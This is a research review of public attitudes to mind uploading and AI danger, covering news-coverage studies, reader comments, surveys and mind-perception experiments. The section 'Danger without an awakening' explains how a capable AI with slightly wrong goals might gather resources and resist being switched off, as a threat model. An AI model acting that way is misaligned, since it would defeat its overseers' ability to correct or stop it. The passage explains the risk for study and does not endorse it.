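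In the 27-country sample, Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 7.2% of the articles that reported any harm. Economic harms such as lost jobs appeared in 25.3%, deception and manipulation in 18.5%, privacy in 13.6% and bias in 13.0%. Of the six broad categories, only environmental harm (1.9%) received less coverage than existential risk. The figure for existential risk was somewhat higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and higher in Europe and the Middle East than in Africa.

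These percentages cover only articles that reported a harm. Existential risk appears in about 2.8% of all 42,853 articles, and some of those concern loss of control or AI that works against human interests and may never use the word "extinction". Even if GPT-4o missed three in ten of the relevant cases and wrongly flagged none, existential risk's share of the articles that reported a harm would rise only from 7.2% to about 10%, still below the figures for bias, privacy, deception and economic harm.

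The choice of categories can affect results more than the coder's mistakes do. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers sorted 12,385 articles from six countries, gathered over the same months, using a different list of risks. One category covered everything from an unreliable chatbot to a system with dangerous powers, and 20% of the US articles fell into it. In the examples they give, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might wipe out humanity. As an estimate of the share of US articles about extinction, 20% would be far too high. The category closest to gradual replacement, which combines over-reliance on AI with loss of human agency, received the least coverage in the sample, at about 9%.

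A story can be gloomy without mentioning extinction, so tone has to be measured separately. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They used two language models to state the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. The keywords that distinguished North American stories included "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which fit stories about corporate dishonesty at least as well as stories about a robot takeover.

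Piper and Pearman also examined 4,000 articles that their search had returned but that were not mainly about AI. They estimated that a North American article had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 41% chance if it was not. In the other regions, an article about AI had a 13% to 15% chance of being negative. After they adjusted for tone, North America's lead in the share of articles with a cautionary moral shrank from 15 percentage points to 5. Most of the negativity in North American coverage of AI therefore reflects how negative North American news is in general. The two models often chose different keywords for the same articles, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single keyword.

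Earlier research found similarly mixed views. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes a study of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz. They found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for its uses in medicine. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports on a more recent study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. That study found fascination with ChatGPT, along with tension and uncertainty about where AI was going.

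Anthis and colleagues analyzed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 people who work in AI. They identify three main debates: how developers should make AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a "digital mind", and whether to slow down. They treat the second and third as distinct, which fits Cave and Dihal's separation of stories. People can argue about whether a machine has a mind without arguing about whether it will kill them. But the three debates overlap in practice, and the list doesn't show how often one leads to another.

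Some researchers look only at articles about extinction. Horvathova's master's dissertation, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, examines how UK news presents AI as an existential threat, who promotes that view and whose voices are missing. Researchers can learn from this kind of close reading who shapes the story, but not how common the story is, because they chose the articles for their subject.

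All these samples end in 2024 or earlier, and extinction has since become much bigger news. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the company, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate such odds. The first part of WNYC's public radio programme *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, on 18 September, also covered the debate.

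The 7.2% from 2022 to 2024 may therefore be too low for today's news. As in 2014, specialists raised the danger and the public responded. Axios adds that Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres, which roughly fits the earlier counts of news coverage.

### What readers write underneath

The most relevant study of reader comments, from February 2020, covers four articles about "smart robots", meaning robots that use AI and learn from their surroundings. The articles appeared between 2013 and 2016, one in *The Economist*, two in the *Guardian* and one in *The New York Times*. The researcher found them through Google News and kept those that seemed fairly neutral and had at least 20 comments. Of the 320 comments collected, 117 were relevant and had a clear theme. The researcher reduced each of these to a short quotation, grouped the quotations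 into 11 themes and counted them.

The largest theme was the "apocalyptic view", the study's term for the view that machines will take over, enslave people or exterminate them. Commenters' most common reason was that robots would come to see humans as useless or as a threat. Some cited Skynet, and some compared humanity's prospects against robots with those of gorillas against humans. A few replied that people could prevent this by guiding how robots develop. Other large themes were military robots and lost jobs. Comments about whether robots should have rights were the most positive.

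The largest theme, social effects of every kind, made up only 39% of the 117 comments, or about 46. This group evidently includes the apocalyptic comments, so at most about one in seven of all 320 readers' comments predicted a machine takeover. The rest were about something else or had no clear theme.

The study has other weaknesses. One person did the coding, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. The search terms included "ethics", which favoured articles that already raised problems. One article supplied 127 of the comments, about 40% of the total. The headline on the *New York Times* piece, that there was no need to flee just yet, may have put the idea of danger in readers' heads. The comments are also at least ten years old, so they don't show how people have written since ChatGPT was released.

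The main difficulty for the claim about uploading is that all four articles were about designed machines. A reader who predicted a robot takeover in the comments on an article about robots was on topic.

Commenters also differ from the public in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix. They have to see the article, open it and care enough to write, and people with no strong feelings usually don't comment. One person can post many times. Moderators delete some comments, and the first few can set the topic for the rest. Readers of a technology section aren't typical of the public, and the *Guardian*'s drew more comments from men than from women. The 2020 study illustrates the difference between commenters and the public. It found the comments remarkably negative, although earlier research had suggested that public opinion of robots was generally positive.

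### How to measure the slide from uploading

No one seems to have analysed the content of news or reader comments about uploading itself, or directly measured how discussion shifts from uploading to the threat of machines. Thornton and colleagues call the public an understudied audience, and even scholars give uploading less attention than related subjects. Vanderbeke (2024) observes in *The Digital Hereafter* that discussions of posthuman life focus more on robots, cyborgs and AI than on uploaded minds.

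Such a study would be fairly easy. Researchers would collect every article about uploading or brain emulation from a fixed list of outlets over several years, so that the sample included quiet weeks as well as March 2026. They would also collect articles about designed AI and about another brain technology, such as implants, from the same outlets and weeks. They would save the comments in order and note which ones were replies to which.

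Two coders would record whether the harm described in each comment falls on an uploaded person, other individuals or humanity as a whole. They would also record whether an upload, its owner or a designed AI causes the harm, and whether the writer seems to be joking. They would check whether the article or an earlier comment had already mentioned the danger, because a reader who responds to a warning from Stephen Hawking in the article didn't raise the subject independently.

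The main result would be the share of comments on uploading articles that raise, unprompted, a threat to humanity from designed AI. The researchers would subtract the equivalent share for articles about brain implants, because some people bring up this threat under almost any article. Articles about designed AI would show how high the share gets when the threat is relevant to the topic. If the share for uploading were about 10%, a thousand independent comments would be enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. But comments on the same article influence one another, so ten comments from each of a hundred articles would be better than a thousand from one viral post.

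## What people say when asked about mind uploading

People asked about mind uploading worry most about what would happen to the uploaded person, such as torture, hacking or a life without meaning. Few choose harm to humanity. But none of the main surveys offered a machine takeover as an answer, so they can't show whether people fear one. Apart from one comparison with AI, all the evidence in this section concerns uploading.

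### How many people like the idea

The survey with the most representative sample comes from Brewer and Cuddy's *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* In February 2024, they asked 1,015 American adults whether they supported or opposed developing a way to upload human minds to a computer. On a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the mean was 1.72, a little below the midpoint. Respondents disagreed strongly, with answers almost as spread out as if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the five options.

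The same people were more favourable to making other planets habitable, with a mean of 2.28. They thought both technologies were slightly more likely than not to arrive, and about equally likely, although Brewer and Cuddy consider both far beyond present abilities. Opposition to designing conscious machines seems firmer. Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) found that 69% of US adults supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023, though asking about a ban is different from asking about support for development.

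Thornton and colleagues asked people about their own choices, after an unusually long introduction. Between February 2023 and February 2024, 128 people from the research platform Prolific spent an average of 71 minutes on a website called Afterlives. A neuroscientist introduced uploading, and then edited clips, with questions between them, told the stories of two fictional uploads. Nathan, from the comedy series *Upload*, lives in a virtual world for the rich. Simon, from the video game *Soma*, has his brain scanned after a car crash in 2015 and wakes in 2104, after a meteor has left only an underwater base intact. He tries to launch a store of scanned minds into space so that something of humanity survives.

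Of these 128 people, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, and many others were unsure. In an online survey that Thornton ran in 2020, mainly in the UK, just over a quarter of 82 people said they would, and almost twice as many said they would not. Thornton and colleagues conclude that people have become more favourable to uploading, but this comparison is too weak to show that. With samples this small, chance alone would produce such a gap more than one time in twenty. The 128 people had also spent over an hour with the stories of Nathan and Simon, while the 2020 group had not. A control group that answered the same questions without the stories would have shown how much the stories affected the answers, but the researchers lacked the money for one. They asked people how favourable they were before and after the stories, but the paper reports only the earlier ratings, which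 were slightly positive.

Surveys conflict on whether richer people are more interested in mind uploading. Mikhail (2023), in *Wealthy Americans will go to the extreme to live longer*, reported a consumer survey in which 41% of higher-income Americans said they would have their brain downloaded to a computer if it meant never dying. Futurism's *Why are we not surprised?* puts the figure for lower-income Americans at 19% and reports that a consultancy and a venture capital firm ran the survey. A partner at the venture capital firm took the results as confirmation that wealthy people will pay for risky new therapies, a conclusion that could benefit an investor. Brewer and Cuddy, however, found less support for uploading among people with higher incomes. Both results could be right, because wanting to use a technology oneself is different from wanting somebody to develop it.

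*BPF's 2015 Attitudes About Brain Preservation Survey*, an older survey by the Brain Preservation Foundation, asked about storing a brain after death in the hope that someone will later revive or upload the person. Of 298 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 29% could imagine signing up for this or for cryonics, which stores the dead at very low temperatures. The share was 37% in households earning more than $50,000 and 25% in the rest. On average, respondents gave existing methods a 14% chance of working.

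### Does science fiction win people over?

Support for uploading was higher among Brewer and Cuddy's respondents who watched more science fiction or followed science and technology news more closely. Their multiple regression controlled for age, gender, education, income, religion, politics, total viewing and other factors. Each step up a four-step scale of science fiction viewing went with about 0.3 points more support, and each step up the news scale with about 0.4. Someone who followed such news very closely would therefore score about 1.3 points higher, out of 4, than an otherwise similar person who ignored it.

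These are differences between people, and they don't show that anyone changed their mind. Films may persuade viewers that uploading is a good idea, but people who already like the idea may choose films about it. General enthusiasm for technology could also lead someone both to watch science fiction and to support uploading. The researchers didn't measure this enthusiasm, so regression can't adjust for it.

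Brewer and Cuddy doubt that many people's feelings about uploading are strong enough to affect what they watch. But they accept that a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether viewing shapes attitudes or the reverse. An experiment could settle this by showing an uploading story to a random half of a group and something unrelated to the other half. Thornton and colleagues showed everyone the same clips, so they had no comparison group.

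Whatever the cause, the correlation doesn't fit the idea that films have taught audiences to fear uploads. Brewer and Cuddy suggest that even a frightening story can make a technology vivid and exciting. Their example is the 1992 film *The Lawnmower Man*, whose horrors helped generate enthusiasm for virtual reality.

### A scientist who wakes up inside a computer

Michael Laakasuo's research group in Helsinki studies whether people think uploading is morally wrong. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. The first involved 268 Americans on Mechanical Turk. The next two took place in a public library in Espoo, Finland, with 160 and 221 volunteers, and the last was an online survey of 303 Finns recruited through university student associations.

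All participants read a version of the same story, based on a procedure Hans Moravec described in *Mind Children*. A scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one at a time and copy each neuron's function to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score.

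The scientist himself wakes up in the story, so readers are not left to decide whether an upload is only a copy. The story also ends before the upload does anything to anyone. Someone worried about an immensely powerful upload might have agreed with the American questionnaire's statement that the scientist was irresponsible. But that answer would have been averaged with religious objections, and the two concerns could not be told apart from the score.

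The first library study is the most relevant to whether people's unease is about machines. The researchers randomly gave each of the 160 volunteers one of four versions of the story, in which the mind moved into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. They thought people might accept the android and the chimpanzee more easily because these are more like humans. Approval did not differ reliably between the versions. According to a University of Helsinki press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), the Finns generally disapproved, whatever the mind moved into.

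Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people object to transferring a mind at all, wherever it ends up. If fear of machines were the main reason for disapproval, transfer to a computer should have bothered readers more than transfer to a chimpanzee. But each version had only about 40 readers, so the study could have detected a large difference but could easily have missed a modest one.

### Disgust, death and the soul

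In all four studies, people who cared more about purity and decency as moral standards approved less of the scientist, and people who liked science fiction approved more. The last two studies also linked disapproval to sexual disgust, which the researchers measured with questions such as how disgusting it would be to overhear two strangers having sex. Disgust at germs and dirt did not predict disapproval.

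This result is strange because the story has nothing to do with sex. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may see uploading as treating a person as an object, much as they see some sexual acts. In the press release, Laakasuo also suggests that a mind able to reproduce by copying itself would make sex obsolete. The studies tested neither idea. The link has kept reappearing in the group's later work, and Laakasuo told PsyPost that they "cannot make heads or tails" of it. It doesn't mean that most readers were revolted. On average, they rated the scientist's act between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 7 for how disgusting or dirty it was.

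Fear of death might make uploading more attractive, and the second library study gives this some support. The more anxious its 221 participants were about dying, the more they approved of the scientist, but the link was weak and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for disgust. They also varied whether the scientist's heart stopped along with his brain and whether the story described how he felt afterwards, but neither change affected approval.

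The researchers report that people who condemned suicide approved more of uploading, and they infer that readers did not see the scientist's act as a kind of suicide. But according to the paper, high scores on the suicide questions indicate acceptance of suicide. If that description is correct, people who accepted suicide approved more of uploading, and the inference fails.

The group later gave the story to 1,007 native English speakers on Prolific. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) compared their approval with their beliefs about the afterlife. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among the 298 people who thought the soul or conscious personality ends at death, 4.21 among the 369 who were unsure and 3.91 among the 340 who expected to survive death in some form. The differences follow the expected order, but all three averages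 are close to the midpoint of 4. People with a strong sense that their life matters in the grand scheme of things also approved somewhat less.

People who already expect to live on after death have less reason to want their minds uploaded. Laakasuo and colleagues point out that this alone would not explain moral disapproval of uploading, because people who don't need glasses don't condemn those who wear them. The researchers suspect that some believers think a scientist who uploads a mind is making a decision that belongs to God. Some of Thornton and colleagues' participants made the same objection to living forever.

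The evidence on religion in general is less consistent. In the 2018 American study, the more religious participants were, the more they disapproved. Among the 160 Finns, this link disappeared when the researchers adjusted for moral values. Brewer and Cuddy, with a much larger American sample, found no relation between the importance of religion to people and their support for uploading. But they asked about developing the technology, and a believer may see that as a matter for scientists while still condemning a man who abandons his body.

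### The researchers' own fear

*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on the same 1,007 people, did begin with a danger to humanity. Some writers on AI safety have warned that a ruthless person might want to be the first upload and use the resulting abilities to dominate everyone else. The paper compared participants' approval of the scientist with their scores on personality tests to find out whether antisocial people are especially attracted to uploading.

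The researchers had publicly registered a prediction that people with more psychopathic traits would be more approving. The link was weak and disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They then replaced psychopathy with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative form of self-interest, which predicted approval more reliably. They argue that this supports the safety writers' concern.

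It supports the concern only slightly. The simple correlation between Machiavellianism and approval was 0.18, so the trait accounts for about 3% of the variation in approval. The correlation for psychopathy was similar, at 0.15. Approving of a fictional scientist also doesn't show that someone wants to be uploaded, much less that they have the money and skill to be first. Approval correlated more strongly, at 0.26, with willingness to harm one person to save several, a view people may hold because they want to reduce suffering.

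The fear that an upload might seize power came from the researchers and the literature they had read. They did not ask participants about it, so the study can't show whether ordinary people share it.

### What people choose to worry about

Thornton and colleagues gave their 128 participants a list of possible drawbacks of uploading and asked each person to rank the three most worrying. A first-place ranking earned three points, second place two and third place one.

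| Worry | Points | What the worry concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Mental abuse or torture | 95 | The uploaded person |
| Life would lose its meaning | 71 | The uploaded person |
| Hacking or lack of privacy | 66 | The uploaded person |
| Being just a copy or clone | 66 | The uploaded person |
| Ownership of one's mind | 64 | The uploaded person |
| Against religious or spiritual beliefs | 64 | Uploading as wrong in itself |
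| Against natural laws | 57 | Uploading as wrong in itself |
| Unequal access, for example only for the rich and powerful | 49 | Other people |
| Hardware failure | 40 | The uploaded person |
| Corrupt or evil minds preserved | 38 | Other people |
| No physical body | 36 | The uploaded person |
| Impact on humanity as a species | 32 | Humanity |
| Life should be finite | 30 | Uploading as wrong in itself |
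| Need for sensory input and output | 9 | The uploaded person |

Worries about the uploaded person received 447 of the 717 points, or 62%. That is only a little more than the roughly 57% they would have received if people had chosen at random, since they make up eight of the fourteen items. The scores of single items are more informative. Torture scored nearly twice the average of 51 points, while the impact on humanity scored well below it.

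The points don't show exactly how many people shared each worry. Anywhere from 11 to 32 people could have produced the 32 points for humanity, so between 9% and 25% of participants ranked it among their top three worries. They may have meant extinction, or a future in which people no longer have bodies, have children or die.

The list had no item about uploads or other machines taking over. Thornton and colleagues wrote it, drawing on earlier research, published literature and popular culture. The wider project also included a survey of specialists from several disciplines, and the researchers found that the public's priorities sometimes differed from those of scientists and policymakers. A list that researchers write in advance can therefore miss what matters to respondents. The item about evil minds comes closest to fear of a dangerous upload, and its 38 points show at least some concern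 about who would get to live on.

Thornton and colleagues read the comments that participants wrote at the end and found no major worry missing from the list. This is only weak evidence that the list was complete, because the participants had just spent more than an hour thinking about what it would be like to be an upload and might otherwise have mentioned killer robots.

Participants also ranked the benefits of uploading. "May allow humanity to survive" scored 48 points, and being there for loved ones after death scored 165. Scores from the two lists aren't directly comparable, but some people evidently saw uploading as protection against extinction. The clips from *Soma* may have encouraged this view, since Simon's store of scanned minds is all that remains of humanity.

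In their own words, people wrote mostly about themselves. When completing the sentence "If I was an upload, I would feel ...", most gave negative answers, and one wrote "Lost and empty, without meaning and reason to live." The thought of no longer being strictly human troubled most people, and only 28% were willing to exist as a copy. Yet a majority thought life as an upload would be worth living. When asked what would make it so, they most often mentioned staying close to the people they loved and still having feelings.

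More people chose a fixed extension of life (41%) than immortality (over a third), and about a quarter wanted neither. One person who wanted neither found "a charm in becoming compost". People who were wary of immortality mentioned boredom, loneliness and having no way to die, and some imagined ending up on a desolate planet as the last of humanity. Those who raised human extinction described it as something an immortal upload might have to live through, and did not suggest that uploads would cause it.

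The Brain Preservation Foundation also asked people for their reasons against the procedure. The most common main reason was cost, followed by lack of proof that it works and fear of waking in a bad condition. This last fear is again about harm to the person, and the foundation remarks that enthusiasts seldom discuss it. The options included selfishness, with overpopulation as the example, but not danger from revived people.

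Of the four dangers, people asked about uploading most clearly raise harm to the uploaded person. They raise harm done by uploads or their owners only indirectly, when they worry about evil minds or about a technology reserved for the powerful. They hardly mention takeover by designed AI or the gradual replacement of humanity, but nobody asked them about either. Many objections don't concern danger. Items describing uploading as contrary to religion, nature or the proper length of life received 151 points, nearly five times as many as the impact on humanity.

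### Who answered

Most of these studies used volunteers who were probably more curious about technology than the average person. The Brain Preservation Foundation told people the topic before they signed up. In the Espoo library, participants walked up to a desk with a sign inviting them to join psychological research. Of the 303 people in the Finnish student survey, 221 were women, and the average age was under 26. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were likely more open-minded than the public.

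Brewer and Cuddy tried harder to match a national population, with quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region. But quotas don't correct for traits they leave out, and everyone in the sample had joined an online survey panel. Their result is the best available estimate of support among American adults, but it doesn't show what opponents feared. The only detailed ranking of fears comes from Thornton and colleagues' study of 128 people, 38% of whom would upload. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of the public could be anywhere from about 30% to 46%.

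Correlations are more likely than percentages to hold for other groups. A sample full of technology enthusiasts will overstate how many people like uploading, but may still correctly show that easily disgusted people like it less. Laakasuo's group found that pattern among Finnish library visitors, Finnish students and English speakers on Prolific, which makes it more credible than any single estimate of how many people approve.

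The most recent survey answers date from February 2024, two years before Eon Systems' video announcing an uploaded fruit fly. The surveys therefore can't show whether the millions of people who saw the video now think differently about uploading a human.

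## Why a machine with a mind can seem threatening

People find a machine creepier when they believe it can feel, but they expect more harm from AI when they believe it acts on its own. AI safety specialists usually argue that the danger comes from a machine's abilities and goals, whether or not it is conscious. Nearly all the evidence concerns robots and designed AI, and no published experiment seems to have measured how threatening people find an upload.

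### Experience and agency

Mind perception is the judgement, right or wrong, that something has a mind. People make it about pets, robots and even cars. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, divide it into two parts. Experience is the capacity to sense and feel things such as pain, fear and hunger. Agency is the capacity to plan, act and control oneself. People judge adult humans to have plenty of both, and robots to have some agency but very little experience.

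Other researchers use the terms sentience and autonomy. Sentience means roughly the same as experience. Autonomy is narrower than agency, because a machine that plans well but does only what its owner asks has agency without autonomy.

### Unease at machines that feel

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots better as they look more human, until a robot looks almost human and becomes unsettling. Gray and Wegner suspected that a humanlike face has this effect because it makes people think the robot can feel. They showed 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar. Some saw its lifelike face and others saw only the wiring at its back. On a scale from 1 to 5, unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning.

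A face may disturb people for other reasons, so Gray and Wegner next used a machine without one. They gave 45 people one of three descriptions of a supercomputer. Unease averaged 1.22 among those told it was like a normal computer but much more powerful, 1.36 among those told it could plan ahead and act independently, and 3.27 among those told it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions.

In a third experiment, 44 people read about a man. He made them more uneasy when he was described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than when he was described as unable to plan (1.98) or as normal (1.88). Gray and Wegner conclude that a mind unsettles people when it breaks their expectations, since people expect humans to feel and machines not to.

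Only about 15 people, mostly of student age, read each description of the computer. The difference was too large to attribute to chance, but it concerns only one imaginary computer. Gray and Wegner also asked only whether people felt uneasy, unnerved or creeped out. They didn't ask whether people expected the machine to hurt anyone, and something can be creepy without being dangerous.

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed viewers the same scene and varied only what they believed about it. According to Digital Trends, 92 people wore virtual reality headsets and watched characters making small talk. Some believed that people controlled the characters, and others that a computer did. Stein and Ohler also varied whether the characters were supposedly following a script or responding by themselves. Viewers showed an aversion to computers that seemed emotionally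 aware. Stein and Ohler suggest that people see empathy as especially human, so a computer that has it threatens their sense of being special.

The result has held up in later work. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments in which people read about a new generation of robots. Participants found robots that could feel the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and control themselves, then robots that were only tools. Gray and Wegner had found no reliable difference between the planning computer and the ordinary one, perhaps because they had so few participants.

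### Harm from machines that act on their own

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) came closer to measuring fear. The researchers asked about realistic threats, such as those to people's safety and resources, and about threats to human identity and uniqueness. According to a summary of the study by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, people who read or heard that a robot was autonomous saw more of each of these threats and were more inclined to halt robotics research.

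Someone may feel that a humanlike robot makes people less special without expecting it to kill anyone, but in practice threats to human identity and human survival are hard to separate. Ferrari and colleagues describe a study in which 900 Japanese respondents watched videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations and commented spontaneously. Many feared that the robots would threaten human relationships, human identity and humanity in general. Many also feared that people would use the robots for evil.

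Pauketat and colleagues tested autonomy and sentience separately, in four experiments with 2,702 US adults in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In the autonomous version, a cool breeze lowers the room's temperature, and Corion switches itself on, abandons its calculations and decides to read about wind instead. In the sentient version, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Other participants read that Corion lacked these abilities.

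Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI may be harmful, for example to future generations. They also rated their support for global bans on developments such as sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans.

| What varied in the story | Participants | Expected harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy only | 254 | Higher if Corion was autonomous | No clear change |
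| Sentience only | 256 | Higher if Corion was sentient | Higher if Corion was sentient |
| Both, with each trait labelled | 741 | Higher if autonomous, no change if sentient | Lower if Corion was sentient |
| Both, without labels | 1,451 | Slightly higher if autonomous, no clear change if sentient | No clear change |

Readers expected more harm from Corion, the machine in the story, whenever it was described as autonomous. Describing it as sentient had this effect only when the story gave no information about its autonomy, and readers then seem to have inferred autonomy from sentience. Those told that Corion could feel rated its autonomy about 37 points higher, out of 100, than those told that it couldn't. A sentient machine may therefore seem dangerous mainly because people assume that anything with feelings also has a will of its own. Pauketat and colleagues favour this explanation, but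 they point out that ChatGPT was released before the later experiments and may have changed how people react to a sentient machine.

The effects on expected harm were small. In the experiment on autonomy alone, the two groups differed by about half a point on the seven-point scale. In the largest experiment, autonomy accounted for 0.3% of the variation in people's answers. One reason may be that the questions concerned AI in general, and a paragraph about one imaginary assistant is unlikely to change anyone's view of AI much. Reactions to current systems could also be quite different, since a chatbot that someone has used every day for a year is nothing like Corion.

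Creepiness and expected harm seem to have different causes. Gray and Wegner's readers were not unsettled by a computer that could plan and act independently, yet autonomy was the one trait that reliably made Pauketat and colleagues' participants expect harm. However, the studies described autonomy differently. Gray and Wegner's supercomputer could plan and control itself, whereas Pauketat and colleagues' Corion ignored its assigned task and chose another.

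### What Americans believe about sentient AI

The Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, questioned 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 for its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years.

Many more people expected harm from AI than believed it was sentient. In the 2021 AIMS survey, about half agreed that AI may harm them personally, and about two-thirds that it may harm people in the United States or future generations. Agreement had risen by 2023, when 48% also agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. These percentages exclude people with no opinion, so they somewhat overstate how common these views are. Even so, many people who fear AI evidently don't think it has feelings yet.

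*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports on a third survey wave of 1,099 people in late 2024. Of these, 17% thought sentient AI existed, 45% thought it didn't and 38% weren't sure. Support for banning its development rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. The higher figure of 69% for 2023 seems to come from a supplementary AIMS survey focused on safety.

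They put the same questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants for the Corion experiments. Only 57% of this group supported the ban, and they saw less risk in AI than the nationally representative sample did. Differences in age, politics and experience with AI didn't explain the gap. Random assignment still makes the comparison between versions of the Corion story fair, but the effects might be larger or smaller in the general public.

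*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that, in the supplementary survey, people who attributed more mind to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tended to see less threat and less existential risk in AI, and to trust it more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if perceiving a mind in a machine made people afraid of it.

The way they measured mind may explain this. Their index averaged 14 capacities, including being friendly with humans, upholding human values and keeping to goals that are safe for humans. Anyone who believes that a chatbot upholds human values will naturally be less afraid of it. When they analysed which answers went together, seeking power, having motives of one's own and deciding one's own goals formed a separate group. Correlating fear with those three capacities would be a better test than correlating it with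 the whole index.

### Danger without an awakening

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it attacks them. The usual argument for risk from designed AI does not require the system to become self-aware. Engineers might train a very capable system whose goals differ slightly from what they intended. Whatever those goals are, the system is more likely to achieve them if it keeps running, controls more money and computing power, and stops people from interfering. A system that is good enough at planning could work this out and resist being switched off. It would not have to feel anything to do this, just as a chess program defends its king without fearing checkmate.

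Bradley and Saad (2025) distinguish two dangers in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. AI systems with the wrong goals might threaten humanity, and people might mistreat AI systems that deserve moral consideration. Consciousness matters more to the second danger. Reducing one danger can also increase the other, since confining a system that can suffer may protect people but wrong the system.

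Consciousness could add to the danger a machine poses to humanity. A machine that suffered would have a reason to turn on its owners, and people who felt sorry for it might give it rights and powers it could misuse. But a system without feelings might have other reasons to resist its owners, and people can feel sorry for a machine that only appears to suffer.

People who expect AI to become dangerous only when it becomes conscious will watch for the wrong signs. They may worry about a harmless chatbot that talks about its feelings and ignore a far more capable system that never mentions any. Even a ban on sentient AI that worked perfectly would allow companies to build a non-sentient machine that could outwit everyone.

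The public's view may be closer to the specialists' than the popularity of a ban on sentient AI suggests. In 2023, 63% of US adults also supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. People use the word "sentient" loosely. When Pauketat and colleagues asked 100 people to rank the capacities that make up sentience, the answers centred on feelings such as pain and pleasure but also included free will, self-awareness and humanlike intelligence. AIMS includes a definition of sentience, but some respondents who want to ban sentient AI may instead have an independent and clever machine in mind.

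### Both a machine and a former person

On Gray and Wegner's account, an upload should be unsettling whether people see it as a machine that has feelings or as a person who has lost them. This is only an inference from their results, because the unfeeling man in their experiment was a biological human.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* comes closest to testing the case. In its five experiments, 3,455 people imagined interacting with future AI systems, the most advanced of which looked and behaved exactly like humans. On average, participants rated even these about as conscious as an ant. Ratings rose if the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain. They rose most if the AI had gradually developed out of a human being and kept that person's memories, much like the scientist in Laakasuo's story whose neurons are replaced by a computer one at a time.

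Ratings of consciousness don't show whether people would fear such a system. They might equally feel sympathy, since Pauketat and colleagues found that people showed more moral concern for AI after reading about a sentient Corion. Although the average ratings were low, participants disagreed strongly, and many gave the more advanced systems very high ratings. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) notes that answers about AI sentience often depend on how researchers frame the question. Specialists are more open to the possibility of a conscious upload. Most participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of 67 experts, thought digital minds were possible in principle, and whole brain emulation was among the ways they might come about.

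The supplementary AIMS survey found general public opposition to uploading, but people can oppose a technology without thinking it dangerous. Researchers could test perceived danger directly with a simple experiment. They would tell some readers of the Corion story that engineers had designed the assistant and others that it was a copy of a particular woman's brain, while keeping its behaviour the same. They would then ask separately about harm from Corion, from uploads and from AI in general.

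Until somebody runs such a test, mind perception can explain only part of why discussion of uploading turns to the threat from machines. A person would have to assume that an upload has a will of its own, expect harm for that reason, and then expect the same of designed AI. People can easily assume that a copied human has a will, but its human origin might reassure those who trust the original. The Corion experiments also suggest that a story about one independent machine barely changes what people expect from AI as a whole. The effect looks too weak to turn a conversation about uploading into one about killer robots without some other influence, such as a famous film about a robot uprising or a warning from Stephen Hawking.

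## How specialists assess the dangers of brain emulation

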